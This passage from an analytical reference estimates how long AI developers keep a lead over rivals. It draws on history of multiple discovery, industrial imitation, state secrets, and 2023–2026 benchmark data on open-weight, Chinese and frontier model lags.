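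For example, if four rivals would each need four years on average, *r* is 0.25, their combined rate is one per year, and the expected exclusivity period is one year. The period has an even chance of ending within about eight months and a 14% chance of lasting more than two years. With eight such rivals, the expected period would be six months.

The formula gives the time until the first rival has the idea. The other three must then find it themselves, unless somebody publishes it or it leaks. On the same assumptions, the last of the four finds it after 8.3 years on average. Independent discovery can therefore end a developer's monopoly fairly soon but leave it ahead of most rivals for much longer.

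The same reasoning leads to the Poisson model of multiple discovery, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed from 1978 onwards. If people find ideas independently and at random, and each idea has μ discoverers on average, the share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is

P(*k*) = μ<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−μ</sup> / *k*!

The historian Derek de Solla Price had already compared this curve with Merton's 264 multiples, using an average of one discoverer per idea. The table repeats the comparison, with the model's numbers scaled to 264 cases:

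| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model fits the data well for two to four discoverers, but it implies that singletons are more common than multiples, contrary to Merton's view. With an average of one discoverer per idea, 37% of ideas have a single discoverer, 26% have more than one, and nobody finds the remaining 37%. Merton's data can't test whether singletons are more common because his list contains only multiples.

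The Poisson model also predicts too few ideas with many discoverers. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found this in all four datasets they tested: Merton's cases, 1,434 cases that Simonton had used, and two newer sets from protein research and citation records. They took this as evidence against Merton's mathematics but for his belief that discoveries are inevitable. Their citation method is a fairly loose test of that belief, because it counts papers that displace the same earlier paper as versions of one discovery, even though those papers may contain different ideas.

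A likely reason for the long tail is that some ideas attract far more searchers than others. When they do, using an average rate in the formula understates how long ideas stay exclusive. For example, if rivals find half of a developer's ideas at a combined rate of two per year and the other half at 0.1 per year, the average rate is 1.05, which implies just under a year of exclusivity. But the first half stay exclusive for six months on average and the second half for ten years, so the true average is more than five years. A few ideas that nobody else is looking for can therefore account for most of a developer's private advantage.

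### Second discoveries that nobody records

Historical lists of multiples, discoveries that more than one person made independently, give a poor estimate of *r* because of how the cases were collected. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such a list shows only that independent discovery is possible, because nobody has counted all the ideas that could have been on it. The record also leaves out many second discoveries. Once somebody publishes a result, other researchers usually stop working on it, and those who had nearly finished may never mention it. Brooke describes Merton's view that discoveries credited to one person are multiples in which the first to publish forestalled the others. For example, if Darwin had not published, someone else would have, as Alfred Russel Wallace almost did.

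The first problem makes independent discovery look more common than it is, and the second makes it look rarer. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) acknowledged the further difficulty that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it without success. This means *n* in the formula is unknown, so we can't work out *r* by counting the people who succeeded.

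Clancy collected studies that come closer to a full count. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biology provides better data. Researchers usually deposit their models of proteins in a confidential database before publication, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see finished work by teams that were beaten to publication. They found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first imply a far lower rate, about 0.02% of successful applications.

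Clancy calculates that if somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance per year of publishing a given idea, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. The formula gives an expected exclusivity period of 33 to 50 years. This is much longer than Lemley's near-simultaneous invention would imply, probably because the two have different kinds of ideas in mind. Lemley discusses famous inventions, while most papers and patents interest few people besides their authors.

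Researchers do crowd around promising problems. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore also considers an illustrative 10% chance per year that someone else finds an important idea, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody does within 20 years. Even that rate implies an exclusivity period of about ten years. Clancy expects rediscovery to take longest for ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people look for them.

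Wars and political divisions allow a different test, because scientists who can't read each other's papers have no reason to drop a problem the other side has solved. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when citations to work from the opposing side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share. The two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended, and they did not make the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and when contact resumed he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on such problems. Isolation can evidently preserve a lead for a long time, although partly because isolated groups stop competing on the same questions.

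### Leaks and imitation

Companies can usually learn about a rival's technology without waiting for an independent discovery. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon rivals learned of their plans and products. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They usually had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

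*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay before one firm's publications or patents cite another's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific findings and 4.8 years for technology. These figures overstate how long the ideas stayed private, because they include the time the second firm needed to build on an idea and write up the result.

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner directly measured the cost and time of imitation in a 1981 study, which Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, measured from the start of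 applied research to the product's launch.

The innovator's lead depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes three years to develop, so a copy takes 2.1 years. An imitator that starts on launch day is 2.1 years behind, and one that first waits a year for technical details is 3.1 years behind. An imitator that hears about the project 15 months after the innovator decides to begin, and starts immediately, could launch only about four months after the innovator. That figure is optimistic, because the imitator would have to work just as fast without a finished product to copy.

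Imitation costs also varied widely around the average. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that was not in any patent. Patents often gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For about half of the innovations, firms believed that patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months, although for about 15% they estimated a delay of four years or more. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper by disclosing what the firm was keeping secret.

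In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major new products and found that the average time between a product's introduction and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They linked the fall to the easier movement of technical knowledge and skilled workers between firms. These times may overstate how long inventors kept a technology to themselves, because a competitor may understand a product for years before it sees enough demand to sell one.

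Even a widely known technique can spread slowly. Mansfield reports that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using important new techniques. Firms that spent heavily on research tended to adopt other people's inventions sooner. An innovator may therefore keep its lead much longer over a rival with few researchers than over one with a strong laboratory.

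### State projects

States have more ways to keep a secret than companies do, but their rivals also have more ways to get it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulates when different countries acquired a number of strategically important technologies. The table below covers four of them, with months added so that the gaps are clearer:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
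| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks | China, 2003 |

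Some of the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviets did not test a comparable bomb until 1955. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and no American did until February 1962. Bostrom chose technologies for which two rich states were already competing, so short gaps are not surprising. The last column is more striking, since most other countries were many years behind, largely for lack of money or motivation.

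The nuclear case has the longest gap in the table, but the basic science was never secret. Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and several countries began to study its military uses. The Manhattan Project got ahead by building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium for bombs. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own plants, and its first large plutonium reactor started only in 1948, so most of the four-year gap went into construction.

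The American government also overestimated its lead. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The monopoly was less useful than its length suggests, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, according to declassified figures.

Cryptography is a better guide to how long ideas stay secret, because it requires no comparable industrial plants. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this work secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and an equivalent of Williamson's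 method in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found an equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977.

GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography to itself for about six years, Cocks's method for four and Williamson's for two, at a time when very few academics worked on cryptography. It made little use of the methods during that time. Until 1997 it also kept secret that it had been first, and without that disclosure historians would have had no record of the earlier discovery. Nobody knows how many other discoveries were classified and never disclosed, so the historical lists are even less reliable for secret work.

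A related secret, the technique for attacking ciphers now called differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer, for roughly 16 years. Researchers at IBM knew of it by 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency, which also knew of it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. IBM and the agency only had to keep quiet, because IBM could design a cipher that resisted the attack without explaining why it was strong.

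### What carries over to AI

AI has several of the features that shortened the time inventors kept other technologies to themselves. Many well-funded developers want the same improvements and build on the same public research, so both *n* and *r* should be far higher than for a typical paper. The main exception is an idea that looks unpromising in advance, such as one that helps only at very large scale. If only one developer ran an experiment large enough to show the benefit, it could keep the idea to itself for a long time.

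Researchers also move between AI companies and bring the kind of know-how that made some of Mansfield's products hard to copy. His measure of imitation included building pilot plants and starting manufacturing, most of which a rival can skip when it adopts a new training method. The 70% figure is therefore probably too high for many AI methods. For advances that depend on very large computing clusters, the atomic bomb is a closer comparison, because a rival may know what to do and still have to build the facilities.

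Theft could matter more in AI than it did for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a stolen design but still needed reactors and plutonium. Someone who stole a trained model's parameters would have the finished product and need only chips to run it. But the thief would not necessarily learn how to train the next model, so the original developer could move ahead again.

Other evidence from industry transfers less well to AI. A competitor could buy a machine or a drug and analyse it, but customers of an AI service see only its outputs. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders don't see even the outputs, and the developer's position is closer to GCHQ's. The pace of progress also differs. A leak after 12 to 18 months mattered less to a firm whose products took years to develop, but frontier AI models improve a good deal in that time. If AI methods leaked only as fast as Mansfield's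 industrial secrets, a developer could still gain a substantial lead in capability.

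## How fast AI methods and capabilities reach rivals

To match an advance in AI, a rival must know that it is possible, know how to do it and be able to pay for the computing power. For example, OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, competitors immediately learned that this approach worked. But OpenAI did not publish its training method, so they had to work it out themselves and get enough chips to train their own models. Launching a product usually shows rivals that an advance is possible, but the leader can keep an advantage for as long as its methods stay secret or it has more computing power.

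### Publication

Publishing a paper makes a method available to everyone at once, and the remaining delay is the time a rival needs to use it. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by the end of that year but did not announce it until December 2021, so outsiders could not see at the time how short OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was. Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3, in May 2022. The lag was about seven months for a rich rival and two years for researchers who needed a comparable model they could study.

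Leading developers now disclose less about their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods. Epoch AI grades its information about GPT-3 as "confident", GPT-4 as "likely" and GPT-5 as "speculative". It has no estimate of the training computation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has a "confident" estimate for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is only indirect evidence about training methods, but a developer that won't disclose how much computation it used is unlikely to publish its best techniques.

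Followers still publish a good deal, and leaders can read it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of two techniques from DeepSeek, and notes that large developers follow the academic literature and can copy smaller ones as easily as smaller ones can copy them. A leader can gain a much larger lead if it keeps its advances private for longer than its rivals do. In the earlier invented example, developer A led by only 18 days when everyone's advances stayed private for three months. If A keeps its advances private for a year while its rivals' still become public after three months, A's lead grows to more than four months, although it discovers no more than before.

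### Staff and inference from products

Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. The closest measurement of how fast such knowledge spreads is still Mansfield's figure of about a year for industrial products. AI researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but Epoch AI notes that they also move the other way. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes probably spread methods quickly among the richest developers but help the others less.

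Rivals can also work backwards from what a product does. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because rivals put much more effort into a goal once they know somebody has reached it. In the rediscovery formula, a launch increases both the number of rivals searching for an idea and the rate at which each is likely to find it.

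The best-known case is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes it as matching o1's performance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but does not say it fully caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. DeepSeek had clearly learned how to build a reasoning model, but R1 was not as good a product as o1, despite similar scores on some tests.

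GPT-4 took longer to match. The first open-weight model to reach its level on WeirdML, Meta's Llama 3 405B, came more than a year later. Cost is a likely reason, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about five times as much computation as training R1. DeepSeek could copy a new method on a modest budget, but matching GPT-4 in 2023 meant paying for a very large training run.

Even a rival that understood a new method on launch day would need time to train its own model. Epoch AI suggests about three months for a training run, during which the leader continues to improve. Followers also have to find out which parts of a method work. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not let them skip most of the research.

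### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It transfers some of a model's abilities without the method that produced them, and a rival can start as soon as it can buy access to the model. DeepSeek demonstrated this by using R1's outputs to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, the one with 7 billion 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9%. Distillation thus worked well for a model with nearly as many parameters as R1 uses at a time (37 billion), and much less well for very small models.

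Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic's accusation is evidence of large-scale copying, but it doesn't establish how much the copying improved the three companies' models.

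Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training data. Its training included other improvements too, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation reduces the computation it needs by a factor of four, it still has effectively 2.5 times less computing power than the leader.

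Broad reasoning ability usually requires reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Training on a rival's outputs cannot fully replace this, so the follower also has to do some reinforcement learning itself.

The leader can make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that developers now hide their models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Leading developers have also asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. They evidently take the threat seriously, though cooperating would also protect their profits. A developer could prevent distillation of its best model entirely by using it only internally.

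### Open weights and theft

Releasing a model's weights gives everyone the finished model, though not the data or methods behind it. Leading developers rarely release the weights of their best models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and it scores about 9 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from followers. Epoch AI notes that two of these, Meta and Alibaba, have shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1.

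Open weights let a capability spread beyond AI developers to people who could not have paid to train the model themselves. Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run at home on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Theft would give one rival the model itself, as an open release does for everyone, in about the time it takes to copy the files. Rivals can distill a model or infer methods from a product only after it launches, but a thief can take a model that its developer uses only internally, and a departing employee can take knowledge of how to build it. Theft and employee departures would matter most if a leader stopped releasing its best systems. Both thief and victim may have reasons to keep quiet, so public records are a poor guide to how often theft happens.

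### How to calculate a lag

A follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple version:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the release date of the follower's model, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had at least the same score. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind at release.

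After that, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If none had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have exceeded six months. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days, even with the same models and scores.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times with resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

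The second figure is probably the fairer summary, because a model that comes out ahead in 5% of the recalculations is more likely behind than level. The average capability gap of 8 points also supports it. Epoch AI compares that gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025. The increase to four months in 2026 is small compared with how much the lag varies between tests.

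Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest at the start, since no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. At the end of the period, none had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The average lag was more than twice the three months for open models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. This is probably partly because the calculation for Chinese models was stricter, counting two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. It is also because some of the best open models, such as Meta's Llama series, were American.

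In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models on cyber tasks. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag was longer in a simulated attack on a company's network, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier for cyber tasks even then. AISI warned that its results don't carry over to other skills.

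The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 more broadly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science, mathematics and cyber tasks. Together with the other tests, it allows a comparison of several lags for one model, which Z.ai released in June 2026:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
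| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All tasks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The longest of these lags is twice the shortest, so a change from three months to four, or from seven to five, means little unless both figures come from the same test and calculation.

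More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks (October 2026) and about 7 months for open models on a test of furniture assembly from photographs (September 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

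These lags are for followers that mostly have far less computing power than the leaders. A closed competitor with similar resources may match an advance sooner, as DeepMind did with GPT-3. An open-weight lag of several months therefore does not mean that any one developer is several months ahead of every rival.

### Why equal scores can hide a gap

Developers can prepare a model for well-known tests, and they choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and estimated a lag of eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by more on PortBench, a private software test (44% to 60%), than on SWE-bench Verified, a public one (74% to 79%).

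CAISI combined the results using a statistical model similar to the one behind Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, this gap means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half.

Something similar happened with GLM-5.2. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. Both cases fit Epoch AI's warning that its index may understate how far behind open models are.

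A model can also reach the frontier in one narrow skill while trailing in others. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the part of software that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published a week after Kimi K3's release, found that it was well behind in cyber skills. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for about 20 of them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that people in Washington still describe China as catching up, although evaluations have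 consistently put its models months behind.

A developer with fewer chips can run fewer copies of an equally good model, which limits how many customers it can serve and how much research it can do with its own AI systems. Followers partly make up for having fewer chips by using models that are cheaper to run. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. If prices reflect the computing power used, which is only roughly true, a developer running the cheaper model on a tenth of the chips could do about a quarter as many tasks.

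Access to chips may also determine whether the lag grows. By late 2026, the US government had tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware suggested that these rules and the new defences against distillation could increase the Chinese lag from 3–6 months to as much as 9. This is a projection, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show such an increase yet. But that model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. If the leaders are improving quickly, a follower can be only three months behind and still have a much weaker model.

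## How long one developer has led on capability tests

Epoch AI has identified the model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index on each day since 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. This record shows whether the same developer stays in the lead, which the lags of open-weight and Chinese models do not. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for the smaller o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

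Epoch AI's record counts a change of lead whenever a new model takes first place, even if the same developer made the previous leader. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, lost the lead after 58 days to OpenAI's GPT-5. If a developer released a slightly better model every week, the median stay in first place would be one week, even if no rival ever passed it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the record as the lead changing hands 17 times and suggested that competition had become much fiercer, but these changes don't by themselves show that developers were overtaking one another.

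### A recount by developer

The following figures count by developer instead. They are this reference's own calculations from Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates. They cover the 1,204 days from GPT-4's release to 30 June 2026 and include only the best model released on any one day.

| Developer | Days on top | Share of days | Longest unbroken spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,035 | 86% | 352 days |
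| Anthropic | 124 | 10% | 84 days |
| Google | 45 | 4% | 23 days |

The leading developer changed eight times, about half as often as the leading model. In the remaining changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. Anthropic and Google each took the lead twice, and OpenAI took it back within three months each time. OpenAI's share is still 80% when counted only from Claude 3 Opus onwards, so GPT-4's first year accounts for only part of it.

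This looks much more like dominance than a median of seven weeks does, but a developer can be first on most days with only a very small lead. OpenAI's share and the number of changes of developer also depend on tiny differences in score. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, and OpenAI's model scored 0.3 points higher. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If both comparisons had gone the other way, OpenAI's share would be 82%, and there would have been 11 changes of developer instead of eight.

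For the months after June, Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index on 17 November 2026, but does not give their scores or order. OpenAI would have led for 87% of the whole period if it led on all of the 140 days since the end of June, and for 77% if it led on none of them.

### How long rivals took to match OpenAI

A lead in time is the period between the release of a leading model and the release of the first model from another developer that scores at least as high. The next table lists these leads, also calculated from Epoch AI's scores, for every OpenAI model that led the index and that a rival had matched by June 2026.

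| OpenAI model | First match from another developer | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Grok 4 | 84 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
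| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

OpenAI's median lead was 84 days, or about 12 weeks. That is longer than the seven weeks a typical model spent on top, but much shorter than the three years during which OpenAI was usually in front. The table includes four rivals, and no single one was always the first to catch up.

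Individual rows are less reliable than the median. Grok 4, from xAI, has the same score as o3 to two decimal places. If it had scored 0.01 points lower, it would not have counted as matching o3, and o3's lead would have been 216 days instead of 84. That change would move the median only to 91 days.

GPT-4 is the only model in the table that led for close to twelve months, the example threshold used earlier, and it fell short by about two weeks. Its lead is also fairly secure statistically. GPT-4 scored 125.8 points, with an uncertainty interval that begins at 121.4, while the best 2023 model from any other developer, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 119.4.

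GPT-4 led Claude 2 by about 6.5 points, which is not unusual by recent standards. Its lead lasted so long because the frontier was moving slowly. The top score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Rivals now pass a given score much sooner, but they may be no closer to the leader at any one moment.

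### From points to months

Epoch AI earlier estimated the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. Dividing a gap in points by 1.25 gives a rough lead in months. The table does this for the best model from each large developer at the end of June 2026, and includes Alibaba as the best of the Chinese developers. The scores and intervals are Epoch AI's, and the last column is calculated from the scores.

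| Developer and best model | Score | Uncertainty interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 | 0.2 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 | 5.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 | 5.4 |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 148.8–161.3 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 | 6.5 |

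At the slower pace of 14 points a year, Google would be 5.3 months behind and Alibaba 6.9 months. Release dates imply similar gaps as of the end of June. The frontier first reached Gemini 3.1 Pro's level on 5 February, a little under five months earlier, and Qwen3.7-Max's level the previous November, a little over seven months earlier.

The two methods give different results for Anthropic. A gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress, but Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro had beaten OpenAI's previous best by 3.4 points in one step, which is nearly three months of average progress. OpenAI therefore reached that level well before Anthropic, but by June Anthropic had caught up.

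How many months a developer trails on a given date also depends heavily on who has released a model recently. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, it was 0.8 points, or less than three weeks, behind the leader, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly equal. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic were still nearly equal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was five months behind because both rivals had released much stronger models. Google had so far added only the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly lower than 3.1 Pro.

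The capability gaps can be converted into differences in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, GPT-5.5 Pro would handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro could, and about three times as long as Qwen3.7-Max could. Epoch AI warns that the index is linear only in its own units, so the relationship may have changed since the launch.

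### How certain the scores are

The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro overlaps with those of all five rivals in the table. The overlap with Fable 5 is almost complete, and the two are best described as tied. For the other four, overlap is weaker evidence of a tie than it seems, because Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, and an error that raises one model's score may raise the others' as well. The intervals appear to reflect such shared errors, since each extends much further above the score than below it.

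If the errors for GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are perfectly correlated, the gap between them is 7.3 points when both are at the top of their intervals and 5.9 when both are at the bottom, which puts Google 4.7 to 5.8 months behind. If the errors are independent, Google could conceivably have been level or ahead. The published intervals alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Epoch AI also recalculates old scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks. The changes are small for models that many people have tested. In a later edition, the scores of o1-mini, o1, o3 and Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed by at most 0.3 points, or about a week of progress. Scores for new models can change more. GPT-5.5 Pro first scored 159, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, and the table from the summer has it at 161.3. The difference equals almost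 two months of progress, although the gaps to other models may have changed less, since their scores could have risen in the same recalculation.

The history of leaders is therefore based on the results available in mid-2026. Scores calculated when each model came out might have put a different one on top. Epoch AI also counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher by any amount. It says several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

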